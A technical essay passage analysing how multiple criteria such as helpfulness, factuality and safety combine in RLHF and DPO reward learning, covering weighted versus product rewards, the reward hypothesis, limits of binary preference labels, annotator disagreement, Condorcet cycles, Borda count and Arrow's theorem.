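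The argument still holds with a KL penalty. The penalty for a mixture of two policies is at most the weighted average of their separate penalties, so we can treat closeness to the reference model as another criterion.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, object that some of the best trade-offs lie in concave parts of the Pareto front, where no weighted sum of the criteria will select them. The smallest example has three responses scored on two criteria, such as helpfulness and safety, with scores of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). None dominates another. With weight w on helpfulness and 1 − w on safety, the weighted sums are 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. The larger of the first two is always at least 5, so no weights select the third response.

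The two results are compatible. The third response, at (4, 4), is a reasonable compromise among single responses. It is not on the Pareto front of policies, though, because a coin toss between the first two responses averages (5, 5), which is better on both criteria.

The coin toss gives half the users dangerous advice, as unsafe as the scale allows, and the other half a useless refusal. The average safety is 5, but no user receives a response with that score, and refusing one user does not undo the harm to another.

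Training would produce this coin toss. With equal weights, β = 0.1 and a reference model that gives all three responses the same probability, the best policy splits almost evenly between the two extremes and gives the compromise about 1 time in 44,000. Raising the weight on helpfulness from 0.5 to 0.55 makes the policy favour the dangerous response over the useless one by about 22,000 to 1. This may partly explain why people find it hard to predict a model's behaviour from these weights.

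Multiplying the criterion scores gives a better result. The products are 0, 0 and 16, so the third response ranks first, and the coin toss has an expected product of 0. The product is still a scalar reward, so RLHF can use it without modification. The scores have to be multiplied within each response before averaging. If each criterion's score is first averaged over the policy's responses and the averages are then multiplied, the coin toss gets 5 × 5 = 25 and again beats the third response.

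Multiplying the scores avoids the problem of units, because doubling the safety scale doubles every product and leaves the ranking unchanged. But the ranking now depends on where zero is. If we add 10 to every score in the example, the products become 200, 200 and 196, so the extreme responses rank first. Adding constants doesn't affect the ranking from a weighted sum, though changing the units can change its ranking. Reward models trained with the Bradley-Terry loss have no natural zero, so a product of their outputs has no definite meaning until someone decides where zero is.

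Other formulas rank the responses differently. If the reward is the product of the three scores, A, B and C get 162 each and rank above a response that scores 5 on everything, which gets 125. A reward equal to the lowest score would put that response first, because its lowest score is 5 and theirs is 3.

### The dispute over scalar reward

Reinforcement learning researchers have argued over the same question in a wider setting, where an agent collects rewards over many steps. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, proposed in 2004, holds that one can think of all goals as maximising the expected sum of a scalar signal. In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh and colleagues, including Sutton, defend a different claim, that maximising a single reward in a rich enough environment will give rise to the abilities that make up intelligence. They say little about conflicting objectives beyond noting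 that a scalar can represent weighted combinations of them and that methods for special cases do not usually generalise.

AlphaZero learned the board game Go from a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. It learned to balance influence against territory, as human players do, without a separate score for either. This worked because the result of the game determines how much territory a given amount of influence is worth. Even if helpfulness, factuality and safety also matter only as means to some final good, a conversation about cold medicine has no such result that a developer can record, so people have to decide how much of one quality to give up for another.

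Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, moved the debate on by working out exactly what the hypothesis assumes. They start from preferences over prospects, meaning probability distributions over what might happen, and prove that a scalar reward can express such preferences if and only if five axioms hold. Four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility. One is completeness, which the Bradley-Terry model also assumes, and the other three are:

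- Transitivity: if the first of three prospects is at least as good as the second and the second at least as good as the third, then the first is at least as good as the third.
- Independence: if one prospect is better than another, it stays better when a coin toss might replace either of them with the same third prospect.
- Continuity: if one prospect lies between two others, some gamble between those two is exactly as good as it.

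Under the fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, adding the same event before two possible futures must multiply the difference in their value by a fixed factor, γ.

The completeness axiom excludes incomparable options. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* objects that accepting the reward hypothesis therefore means accepting that no goal can include such options. The continuity axiom excludes absolute priority of one objective over another, and Shakerinava and colleagues build their two-part reward by dropping continuity and keeping the other axioms.

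Independence rules out a goal many developers have, which is to maximise one average while keeping another above a threshold. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) trains language models this way. Following an example by Bowling et al., suppose the aim is the highest average helpfulness with an average safety of at least 4. Then C is better than B, because B's safety is only 3. Now suppose a coin toss replaces either response with A half the time. B-or-A averages 7.5 for helpfulness and 4.5 for safety, and C-or-A averages 6 and 7.5. Both now meet the threshold and B-or-A is more helpful, so the preference has reversed. One can read this as a flaw in the goal or as a reason to doubt the axiom. If the threshold exists because each unsafe response harms someone, the reversal looks like a flaw, since adding A has made none of the B responses safer. If the threshold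 represents a budget, such as the number of complaints the company can handle, the reversal makes sense.

RLHF's KL penalty appears to conflict with the independence axiom, which implies that a mixture of two equally good options is no better than either. Suppose two responses have equal rewards and equal probability in the reference model. The KL penalty makes an even mixture of them strictly better than always giving one. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) treats the closely related case of a bonus for randomness, and argues that the bonus is consistent with independence if the axiom covers only chance events in the environment and not the agent's own random choices.

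Skalse and Abate's theorem about weighted sums applies to goals stated in terms of a policy's average scores. Apart from degenerate cases, it shows that no single reward can express four natural goals of this kind: absolute priority, raising the lowest average, counting how many averages reach a target, and maximising one average while another stays above a threshold. The three-response example shows why raising the lowest average fails. Under that goal, the coin toss between two responses, with averages of (5, 5), ranks above either response alone, because each has a lowest average of 0. But the expected reward of the coin toss lies halfway between the rewards of the two responses, so it cannot exceed both.

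The result is about ranking all policies. Skalse and Abate show that some scalar reward will always rank a single chosen policy highest, provided the policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state. Silver and colleagues likewise note that one can choose a reward to encode any behaviour. To this extent, the two sides are answering different questions. The stricter question, whether a reward can rank all policies, seems the right one for language models, because training stops well short of the best possible policy and the reward has to rank the imperfect policies that training passes through.

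Skalse and Abate also prove that no reward based only on the current state and action can express risk aversion, such as preferring a certain 5 to a 50% chance of 11, across all environments. This result matters less here because it excludes environments shaped like a tree, where each state has only one possible history. Text generation has this shape, since the state is the text so far. The developer can therefore express risk aversion by replacing the reward for a complete response with its square root, which gives 2.24 for the certain 5 and an average of 1.66 for the gamble. Having only one history per state is also why the product score works and why the axiom about time causes almost no problems for chat responses.

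Later papers have narrowed the disagreement. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) criticises the reward hypothesis but concedes that having many drives does not refute it, because a fixed function can combine them and the state can include any weights that depend on context. The exception, on this account, is a drive that only has to reach a minimum, but whether a scalar reward can express that minimum depends on where it applies. A reward can enforce a minimum for each response by giving 1 to responses that reach 4 on every criterion and 0 to the rest, but Skalse and Abate's theorem rules out a scalar reward for a minimum on the policy's averages. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) extends the criticism to language models, objecting that RLHF relies on the assumption that complex normative judgements can be flattened into one dimension.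 That objection is too general, because one number can reflect intricate judgements about a single response.

Vamplew and colleagues make another argument, which none of these results addresses. When an agent's goals change, it can calculate the new reward at once if it has seen the separate scores, but not if it has only ever seen a scalar reward. Suppose the weights change from the first row of the table to the second. A developer who has stored A's reward vector of (9, 3, 6) can calculate that its new reward is 5.1. The old reward of 6.6 isn't enough to determine this, because a response with scores of (6, 6, 9) also gets 6.6 under the first weights but gets 6.9 under the second.

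## What does a single binary comparison leave out?

A developer who stores only the rewards, 6.6 for response A and 6.3 for response B, loses the three criterion scores behind each one but can still see that A leads by 0.3. A binary label records only that A won.

If responses A and B don't tie on helpfulness, factuality or safety, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible patterns of which response is better on each criterion. Recording the pattern takes three bits, but a binary label holds only one. Suppose the label favours A, and the judge never prefers a response that is worse on all three criteria. The label then rules out only the pattern in which B is better on everything, so A may be better on all three criteria, two or just one.

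The label also leaves out the size of each difference. The differences in helpfulness, factuality and safety are 3, −6 and 3 for A against B, and 1, 1 and 1 for B against D. Both pairs get the label "first response better" under the weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, even though A scores six points lower than B on factuality.

### The size of a difference

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, show why the size of an improvement matters when a developer chooses between models. Suppose one model corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100 units, and another improves the style of two other answers by 0.2 units each. The second model wins on two of the three prompts, but the first is far better. They prove that no algorithm given only which response won can pick the best available model for every possible set of preferences.

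The Bradley-Terry model infers how much better one response is than another from how often people choose it. But frequency shows only how predictable a choice is, so fixing an obvious spelling mistake can count for as much as correcting dangerous medical advice. Most datasets also contain only one comparison of each pair, so there is no frequency to observe. A reward model can partly make up for this by learning from similar pairs, but the spelling fix can still count for as much as the medical correction.

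Whitfill and Slocum instead asked people how much they would pay to replace one response with the other. Five labellers gave more than 25,000 such judgements in total, and reported that each took 6–10% longer than choosing a winner. Replacing a spreadsheet error message with a real answer about data structures was valued at 6.34, while replacing an explanation of the term "nuclear family" with a more formal one was valued at 0.13. A model trained on these amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained on binary labels, but the test favoured the first model because it was trained on the same kind of data it had to predict. A price is still one number per pair, so a price for A over B would merge the gain in helpfulness with the loss of factuality.

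### A target with no uncertainty

A judge could rate four responses with a probability distribution, such as 40% for A, 30% for B, 25% for C and 5% for D. This would show that A and B are close and that D is poor. Sun and colleagues point out that a DPO pair amounts to a much cruder distribution, with probability 1 on the preferred response, 0 on the other and no information about the rest. They call this target degenerate because it has zero entropy, meaning no uncertainty.

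To see the effect on training, write z for the difference between the two implicit rewards in DPO:

z = β · log(π(A) / π₀(A)) − β · log(π(B) / π₀(B)).

When a label favours A, the loss is −log σ(z), where z is A's reward score minus B's. The loss is 0.31 at z = 1, 0.05 at z = 3 and 0.007 at z = 5, and it keeps falling as z grows, so a single label has no finite optimum. Training on that label increases z whether the judge barely preferred A or had no doubt, and only the other training pairs and the end of training limit the increase.

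The loss also depends only on A and B. Suppose β is 0.1, and training halves the probability of A and divides that of B by ten. The loss falls from 0.69 to 0.62, although both responses have become less likely. The lost probability has gone to other responses, possibly including D, and the label contains no information about which of them should have it.

This argument is strongest for pairs that one judge labels once. If 100 judges compare A with B and 73 choose A, the average target is 73% to 27%, and the loss is lowest at z = 1. Soft labels have a similar effect because they replace the 1 and 0 with numbers such as 0.95 and 0.05. The method in *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) takes much smaller training steps on pairs with a label near 0.55 than on pairs with a label near 0.95. Sun and colleagues go further with λ-DPO, which uses a distribution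 over all the candidate responses. But a soft label for an overall verdict still doesn't show why the verdict is uncertain. The two responses could be close on every criterion, or one could be much better on one criterion and much worse on another.

### Opposite labels for the same pair

Developers who have a separate label for each criterion can compute a DPO loss for each and add the losses with trade-off weights. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality*, call this DPO loss weighting and use it as a simple baseline. Suppose helpfulness favours A and has weight w₁, while factuality favours B and has weight w₂ = 1 − w₁. The combined loss is

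L(z) = −w₁ · log σ(z) − w₂ · log σ(−z).

The slope of −log σ(z) is −(1 − σ(z)), and the slope of −log σ(−z) is σ(z). The slope of the combined loss is therefore

−w₁ · (1 − σ(z)) + w₂ · σ(z) = σ(z) − w₁.

This is zero when σ(z) = w₁, that is, when z = ln(w₁/w₂). The point is a minimum because σ(z) rises with z. For weights of 0.7 and 0.3, z is about 0.85. With β = 0.1 and equal probabilities in the reference model, a policy at this minimum produces A about 4,800 times as often as B.

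The criterion scores do not appear in the solution. A leads by 3 on helpfulness and B by 6 on factuality, so a weighted sum of the scores puts A ahead by 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 6 = 0.3. If A led by only 0.1 and B by 9, the weighted sum would put B ahead by 2.63, but minimising the weighted loss would still give z = 0.85, which ranks A first.

With more criteria, the weighted loss is lowest when σ(z) equals the total weight of the criteria that favour A, so it works like a weighted vote. Suppose helpfulness, factuality and safety have weights 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. Helpfulness and safety favour A and together weigh 0.5, so the optimum is z = 0 and training leaves A and B in the same proportion as in the reference model, even though the weighted sum of scores puts B ahead by 1.5. All three criteria favour B over D, so the loss pushes z up without limit, although B is only one point better on each.

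Li and colleagues write that the two losses for a conflicting pair are opposite, L₁ = −L₂. The losses do push in opposite directions, but they are not negatives of each other. Both are always positive, and L₁ = L₂ − z. At the start of training, each is 0.69. Their slopes, −(1 − σ(z)) and σ(z), always have opposite signs but are equal in size only at z = 0. If L₁ = −L₂ were true, weights of 0.7 and 0.3 would give a total loss of 0.4 · L₁, which has no minimum, and training would follow only the helpfulness label. The actual weighted loss has a minimum, at a compromise between the two labels.

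For one pair, no change can lower both losses at once, because both depend only on z. Across a whole dataset, however, a change to the model's parameters may lower both by improving helpfulness on some pairs and factuality on others. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) points out that following the weighted sum of the two gradients can miss such a change.

Research on mistaken labels has led to the same formula. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels*, let a share q of the labels for a pair favour the first response, and multiply the losses for the two kinds of label by g⁺ and g⁻. The optimum is then

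z = ln(q / (1 − q)) + ln(g⁺ / g⁻).

With one label from each criterion, q is one half and the first term disappears, leaving ln(w₁/w₂). With equal weights but 70 labels from helpfulness judges and 30 from factuality judges, the second term disappears and z is again 0.85. A developer who pools comparisons therefore unintentionally sets the trade-off weights by how many labels they collect for each criterion. *No Preference Left Behind* (2024) studies disagreement between groups of people. There too, the losses for opposite labels offset each other, and DPO leaned towards the majority. Pooled comparisons can also form Condorcet cycles.

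*Provably Robust DPO* (2024) describes conservative DPO, which assumes that a fraction ε of labels are wrong. It gives weight 1 − ε to the ordinary loss and ε to the loss with the label reversed. If ε is 0.3, this is the same loss as for a pair on which two criteria disagree, with weights 0.7 and 0.3. Training has the same effect whether the 0.3 represents a sound objection to response A's false claim or the chance that a labeller clicked the wrong button.

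### What a 50/50 split can mean

Collecting many labels for one pair shows how often people disagree, but not why. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out exactly how much such labels can reveal. In their model, each annotator has a stable type. For a given pair, an annotator answers +1 if the first response is better, −1 if the second is better, and 0 for anything else, such as a tie or a refusal to compare. An annotator who would answer 0 but has to choose tosses a fair coin. Write m for the average answer of one type and a for its chance of answering 0. Three quantities describe the whole population:

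- The average direction μ is the mean of m over all annotators, and runs from −1 to 1.
- The persistent disagreement τ is the variance of m between annotators. It measures stable differences between people, and leaves out each person's own inconsistency.
- The non-binary mass α is the mean of a, the overall chance that an annotator has no strict preference.

The first response wins a share (1 + μ)/2 of the forced choices, so the labels determine μ. The theorem states that anonymous labels determine nothing else. Every combination of τ and α with

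α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

produces the same labels. The limits hold because a type that answers 0 with probability a has an average answer between −(1 − a) and 1 − a. Since |m| is at most 1, m² ≤ |m| ≤ 1 − a, and averaging over annotators gives μ² + τ ≤ 1 − α. Conversely, Saravanan and colleagues construct a population for every combination within the limits.

When the labels split 50/50, μ is zero and three very different populations fit:

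| Population | τ | α | Annotators who give the same answer twice | Annotators who abstain if they can |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure noise: each answer is +1 or −1 at random | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0% |
| Stable split: half always choose A and half always choose B | 1 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Universal indifference: nobody has a strict preference | 0 | 1 | 50% | 100% |

A developer might average out the noise in the first case, train different models for the two groups in the second, and ask for more detail in the third. Collecting more labels of the same kind doesn't help the developer choose among these options. Saravanan and colleagues prove that any test that uses these labels to tell two such populations apart is wrong at least half the time for one of them.

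We can measure τ by asking the same annotators to make the comparison twice. For annotators of a given type, the product of the two answers averages m². Over the population it averages μ² + τ, so subtracting μ² gives τ. For example, if 70% of labels favour A, two different annotators will disagree 42% of the time. If annotators also contradict their own earlier answers 42% of the time, there is no persistent disagreement. If they never contradict themselves, 70% of them firmly prefer A and 30% firmly prefer B. In general, the difference between the two rates is τ/2. The method assumes that the second answer is independent of the first, given the annotator's type. If annotators remember an arbitrary first answer and repeat it, the method will count noise as persistent disagreement.

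An "abstain" option measures α directly as the share of annotators who choose it. Distinguishing ties from incomparable responses would require two separate options, as in the four-label model of Drago and colleagues. Without an option to abstain, even the estimate of μ may be wrong, because undecided annotators may not split evenly between the two responses. If 40% of annotators cannot decide and all pick the longer response, while the other 60% split evenly, the longer response wins 70% of the labels although μ is zero.

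Saravanan and colleagues tested these methods only on simulated data. In one simulation, they gave 360 comparisons the same range of values for μ but different reasons for disagreement. A rule based on single labels could identify the reason no better than chance, whereas repeats and abstentions together recovered it. However, guaranteeing correct classification when differences are small takes many repeats. Their formula requires about 20,000 repeated answers per comparison for 95% confidence that all 360 are classified correctly. This bound is conservative, but it suggests measuring τ and α on a small sample of pairs rather than throughout a dataset.

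The theorem is about types of annotator. The paper lists "evaluation rubric" among the things a type may represent, but treating helpfulness, factuality and safety as types is an application of the theorem, not a result of the paper. On this reading, a conflict between helpfulness and factuality could produce any of the three populations in the table. If half the annotators always judge by helpfulness and the other half by factuality, the result is a stable split. If each annotator switches between the two, the result looks like noise, and if everyone weighs both and can't decide, it looks like indifference. Even correct estimates of τ and α would not identify which criteria were in conflict.

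### Asking about each criterion

The direct way to find out what a single comparison leaves out is to ask people for a separate comparison on each criterion. *Preference learning along multiple criteria* (Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues, 2021) develops a method for choosing among options using such comparisons. Its example has two driving policies for an autonomous car, one built for comfort and one for speed, and a third that mixes them equally. Overall, 60% of people prefer the comfortable policy to the fast one.

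The usual theory assumes linearity, meaning that the share of people who prefer a mixture is the average of the shares for its parts. The mixture should then get ½ × 50% + ½ × 40% = 45% against the comfortable policy and 55% against the fast one. But in the example, most people prefer the mixture to each policy because it does acceptably well on both comfort and speed. We couldn't infer this from the single overall comparison between the comfortable and fast policies.

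Bhatia and colleagues assume linearity only for each criterion separately. Comparing two policies gives a score vector, which lists the share of people who prefer the first policy on each criterion. The designer specifies a target set S of acceptable score vectors. If S contains a vector, it must also contain every vector that is at least as high on all criteria. One of their target sets requires at least 40% on both comfort and speed, and another requires at least 30% on each and a combined score of at least 90%.

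The Blackwell winner is the mixture whose score vector stays closest to the target set against its worst opponent:

π* = the π that minimises the maximum over π′ of distance(P(π, π′), S),

where P(π, π′) is the score vector for π against π′. The name comes from David Blackwell, who studied games with several payoffs in 1956. With a single criterion and a target of at least 50%, the definition gives the von Neumann winner, a mixture that wins or ties against every alternative under the usual linearity assumption.

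Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 85% of people find the first policy more comfortable than the second and 15% find it faster. The first policy's score vector against the second is then (85%, 15%), which lies outside both target sets. The equal mixture gets 32.5% for comfort and 67.5% for speed against the first policy, and the reverse against the second. It therefore meets the second target and misses the first by 7.5 points. No other mixture does better against its own worst opponent, so the equal mixture is a Blackwell winner for both sets.

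For every set of trade-off weights, some target set leads to the same winners, but the reverse is not always true. Bhatia and colleagues prove that in some cases every choice of weights either selects something other than the Blackwell winner or makes all mixtures tie. However, their method needs more data. The number of comparisons grows in proportion to the number of criteria and to the square of the number of options, so the method is more practical for five driving policies than for the vast number of possible responses to a prompt.

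The researchers tested the idea in simulated driving on an empty road, among cones and among other cars. They programmed five policies, here called slow, fast, conservative, obstacle-seeking and opportunistic. In the first phase, 50 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk judged which policy in each of the ten pairs was less aggressive, more predictable, quicker, more conservative and less likely to collide, and which they would rather ride with overall. The conservative policy won the overall comparison against each of the others. It also won under all nine sets of weights that the researchers tried for the five criteria, including the participants' average ratings of each criterion's importance.

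The researchers chose two target sets before collecting the data and computed a Blackwell winner for each. The first set required a minimum on every criterion, with the highest minimum for collision risk. The second required at least 25% on every criterion and a combined 90% for low aggression and low collision risk. The winner for the second set was 65% opportunistic and 31% conservative, with small shares of the other three.

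In the second phase, 41 people compared the two mixtures with the original policies. The mixture for the second target set beat the conservative policy with 66% of the votes (p = 0.0298 in a one-sided test). The mixture for the first set lost to the conservative policy, which got 71% of the votes, and to the opportunistic policy, which got 61%. Keeping the criteria separate thus helped with one target set and hurt with the other. The positive result is fragile, since doubling the p-value to account for testing two mixtures raises it to about 0.06.

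The mixed driving policies drew a new policy every 18 time steps, and the courses with cones and cars lasted 80 steps, so a viewer saw a blend of policies within one trip. But each user of a language model would get only one of the mixed responses, so the success of a mixed driving policy is weak evidence for mixing responses.

The first-phase votes allow a check on linearity. Averaging them predicts that the successful mixture would get 42% of the overall vote against the conservative policy, but it got 66%. Linearity also fails for most of the separate criteria, although Bhatia and colleagues assume it holds there. The averages predict 44% for being more conservative, and the mixture got 71%. For aggression, predictability and collision risk, the mixture beat the prediction by 14 to 21 points. The prediction was close only for quickness, at 43% against 44%. The two phases used different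 people, which may account for some of the difference between the predicted and actual votes.

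## Can comparisons made under different criteria contradict one another?

Each criterion ranks the responses about cold medicine consistently. Leaving out D for now, the order from best to worst is A, B, C for helpfulness; B, C, A for factuality; and C, A, B for safety. But A ranks above B on two of the three criteria, B above C on two, and C above A on two. Following the majority of criteria on each pair therefore produces a cycle. This is called a Condorcet cycle, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who described such cycles in elections in the 1780s.

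A single person can produce this cycle by always choosing the response that is better on two of the three criteria. In 1954 the mathematician Kenneth May asked 62 students to choose one from each pair of imaginary marriage partners, who differed in intelligence, looks and wealth. The choices of 17 students formed a cycle.

### No set of rewards fits the cycle

Suppose each labeller applies one criterion, picked at random with equal chances, and a developer pools the labels. A then wins 2/3 of its comparisons with B, B wins 2/3 of its comparisons with C, and C wins 2/3 of its comparisons with A. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of a win, ln(p / (1 − p)), equal the difference between the two rewards. For p = 2/3 the log-odds are ln 2, or about 0.69. The differences between any three rewards cancel when we go round the loop:

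(r(A) − r(B)) + (r(B) − r(C)) + (r(C) − r(A)) = 0.

To match the labels, this sum would have to be 3 ln 2, or about 2.08, so no rewards can reproduce the labels. Dong, Yu and Poupart open *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) with an example that uses the same three win rates, and they call this sum the cycle sum.

The best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three responses the same score, so it predicts 50% for every pair, with a loss of ln 2, or 0.693 nats per comparison (a nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms). A model that could give each pair its own probability would reach 0.637. The difference of 0.057 is all the information the labels hold about these pairs, since a model fitted to no labels could also predict 50% for every pair and get a loss of 0.693. DPO fitted to the same labels would leave the relative probabilities of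 the three responses as they were in the reference model.

Comparisons can fail the cycle-sum test even when they contain no Condorcet cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 2/3 of the time. The ranking A, B, C agrees with every majority, but the cycle sum is ln 2 + ln 2 − ln 2 = ln 2 instead of zero. Given the first two percentages, the Bradley-Terry model would need A to beat C 80% of the time, so a scalar reward can give the right order but cannot match all three percentages.

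Two criteria can produce only this milder failure. If one criterion supplies more of the labels for every pair, the majority label always matches that criterion's order, which has no cycle. If both supply equally many labels, every pair on which they conflict is tied.

Most datasets have a single label per pair, which makes cycles hard to recognise. In the example, single labels for the three pairs form a cycle with probability (2/3)³ + (1/3)³ = 1/3. Labels chosen by coin toss would form one with probability 1/4, so a cycle in the data is only weak evidence of a conflict between criteria.

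### A dominated response picks the winner

The table includes D again and shows how often the response in each row beats the response in each column when a third of the labels come from each criterion.

| | A | B | C | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 5/3 |
| B | 1/3 | – | 2/3 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 2/3 | 1/3 | – | 1/3 | 4/3 |
| D | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | – | 1 |

If every pair gets the same number of labels, the best-fitting rewards are 0.53 for B, 0.17 for A, −0.17 for C and −0.53 for D. Adding D breaks the tie between A, B and C in favour of B, the only response that dominates D, even though nobody has changed their mind about A, B or C. The fitted model predicts that B will beat A 59% of the time, but A wins 67% of the labels comparing them. With β = 0.1 and equal probabilities in the reference model, the best policy produces B about 35 times as often as A.

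Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove the general rule behind this. When the data cover all pairs equally, Bradley-Terry fitting ranks responses by their average win rate. At the minimum of the loss, the slope with respect to each reward is zero, which means that for every response a

sum over the other responses c of σ(r(a) − r(c)) = sum over the other responses c of p(a, c),

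where p(a, c) is the share of labels that prefer a to c. The fitted model therefore predicts the right total of wins for each response, even where it gets individual pairs wrong. If a has a higher reward than b, its predicted total is also higher, because a has the better predicted chance against every third response and a better than even chance against b. So the order of the rewards is the order of the win totals.

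This is the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule in which each voter gives a candidate one point for every candidate ranked below it. Here each criterion counts as a voter and each response as a candidate. A gets 3 points for helpfulness, B gets 2 and D gets 1. With the points for factuality and safety added, the totals are B 6, A 5, C 4 and D 3, three times those in the table.

The Borda order B, A, C, D contradicts the majority on three of the six pairs: A and B, A and C, and C and D. Because the majority preferences form a cycle, any order must contradict the majority on at least one pair, but the order A, B, D, C does so only on A and C.

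The result also depends on which responses are in the pool. Replacing D with a slightly worse version of A, with scores of 8, 2 and 5, puts A first. Replacing D with a slightly worse version of C puts C first. In preference training, the pool is usually whatever the model sampled, so a model that often produces slightly worse versions of one response can raise that response's reward without anyone intending it. Social choice theorists, who study how to combine preferences, say that such a rule violates independence of irrelevant alternatives.

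Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input. They list different objectives and different people as separate kinds of hidden context, and the theorem covers both. To illustrate differences between people, they imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about grants for poorer students, so Borda count ranks that information low. Averaging everyone's utility would rank it high, because it matters greatly to the minority who need it.

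The Borda order matches the order of average utility if the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response, independently. That condition is implausible when the hidden context is the criterion being used, because a change that makes a response more helpful often makes it less safe. With equal weights, A, B and C each have an average score of 6, with or without D. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no deterministic method can always recover the order of average utility from comparisons, even with unlimited data.

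### Arrow's theorem with criteria as voters

Could a better rule than Borda avoid these problems? In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every rule for combining rankings has some defect of this kind. The alternatives may be policies, candidates or, in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014), "just about anything". Nor do the rankings have to come from people. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) applies the theorem to AI benchmarks, with metrics in the place of voters. With criteria as the voters and responses as the candidates, Arrow's conditions are:

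- Universal domain: the rule gives a result for every combination of orders that the criteria might produce.
- Ordering: the result is a complete and transitive ranking, possibly with ties.
- Pareto: if every criterion puts one response above another, so does the result. This is respect for dominance.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the result for two responses depends only on how each criterion orders those two.
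- Non-dictatorship: there is no single criterion whose order the result always follows.

With at least three responses and at least two criteria, no rule meets all five.

A standard proof uses the orders in the example in its key step. A group of criteria is called decisive if the combined ranking puts one response above another whenever every criterion in the group does, regardless of the other criteria. If helpfulness and factuality together are decisive, the combined ranking puts B above C, because both criteria do. If it also puts A above B or ties them, it must put A above C, which only helpfulness supports. Otherwise it puts B above A, which only factuality supports. In both cases, one criterion overrides the other two on a pair of responses.

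That criterion then decides every pair of responses. Suppose it is helpfulness, which prevailed for A over C. For any other response D, suppose helpfulness ranks A above C and C above D, while the other criteria rank C above both A and D. The combined ranking puts A above C, as before, and C above D by the Pareto condition, so it puts A above D. Since the other criteria could rank A and D in either order, independence implies that helpfulness alone decides that pair. Similar steps cover every other pair. The Pareto condition makes the group of all criteria decisive, and splitting a decisive group in two always leaves one decisive part, so repeated splitting ends with a single decisive criterion, a dictator.

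Familiar ways of combining criteria each give up a condition:

| Rule | Condition it violates |
|---|---|
| Follow the majority of criteria on each pair | Ordering, because of cycles |
| Use dominance alone | Ordering, because some pairs stay open |
| Borda count, and so Bradley-Terry fitting | Independence |
| Safety first, other criteria only to break ties | Non-dictatorship |
| Weighted sum of the criterion scores | Independence |

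Weighted sums and Borda violate independence for different reasons. With equal weights, A and B tie at 18. If B's factuality score falls from 9 to 4, every criterion still orders A and B as it did, but A now leads by 18 to 13. Adding or removing D can change how Borda orders A and B, but it never changes how a weighted sum orders them. Arrow's independence condition requires a rule to ignore both other responses and the size of the differences. A developer who has criterion scores has no reason to accept the requirement about size.

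### Does the theorem apply to criteria?

The economist Amartya Sen avoided the theorem's conclusion by giving the rule more information than rankings. Numerical scores provide that information only if they are comparable across criteria. Without common units, A's lead of 3 on helpfulness and B's lead of 6 on factuality could equally be leads of 100 and 1. Only the direction of each lead would have meaning, so the scores would give the rule no more information than rankings do.

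Philosophers of science have argued about the same problem since 2011. *Theory Choice with Ordinal Grading* (Boyer Kassem, 2026) lists the historian Thomas Kuhn's criteria for choosing between scientific theories: accuracy, simplicity, consistency, scope and fruitfulness. Kuhn held that scientists may reasonably weight these differently, so no single algorithm is the right one. In *Theory choice and social choice*, Okasha (2011) treated the criteria as Arrow's voters and concluded that there may be no acceptable algorithm at all. He proposed Sen's solution to avoid this conclusion.

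In a reply also titled *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, Stegenga objected that this solution is unconvincing for scientific theories. A scientist who decides how much accuracy to give up for simplicity has not shown that this rate is correct. The objection has less force for language models, because a company may decide how much risk it will accept for more helpful answers, and that decision settles what its assistant should do, even if others criticise it.

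*Evaluating competing theories via a common language of qualitative verdicts* makes a milder proposal, which is to compare theories by expressing their verdicts in shared qualitative terms. The ratings from 1 to 5 in *UltraFeedback* could serve as this common language, but only if a 4 for helpfulness is as good as a 4 for factuality.

Michael Morreau instead challenged Arrow's universal domain condition. He argued that the criteria for choosing between Copernican and Ptolemaic astronomy can rank the theories in only a few ways, so a rule doesn't have to handle every combination of rankings. Okasha later replied to both critics. Morreau's way around Arrow's theorem looks less promising for a reward model, which has to score many responses to widely varying prompts and will meet many different combinations of rankings.

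Partial restrictions on how the criteria rank responses could still prevent cycles. *Beyond Arrow* cites a 1966 theorem of Sen's that gives one such restriction for majority voting. With three criteria and no ties, there are no cycles if, in every set of three responses, some response is never ranked first, or never second, or never last. The example fails this condition because A, B and C each take all three places. A detailed response, a cautious one and an intermediate one would satisfy it if no criterion ranked the intermediate one last.

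The analogy is weakest where it treats each criterion as one voter. Counting every person once has a moral justification, but the number of criteria depends on how a developer divides up quality. Suppose a developer splits helpfulness into following the instruction and working out the user's intention, and both order the responses as helpfulness did. A now beats B and B beats C, each by three to one, but A ties with C, so the cycle disappears even though the responses haven't changed. People, unlike criteria, also have interests of their own, and Siththaranjan and colleagues note that under the Borda count an annotator may gain by misreporting a preference.

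### The probability of a cycle

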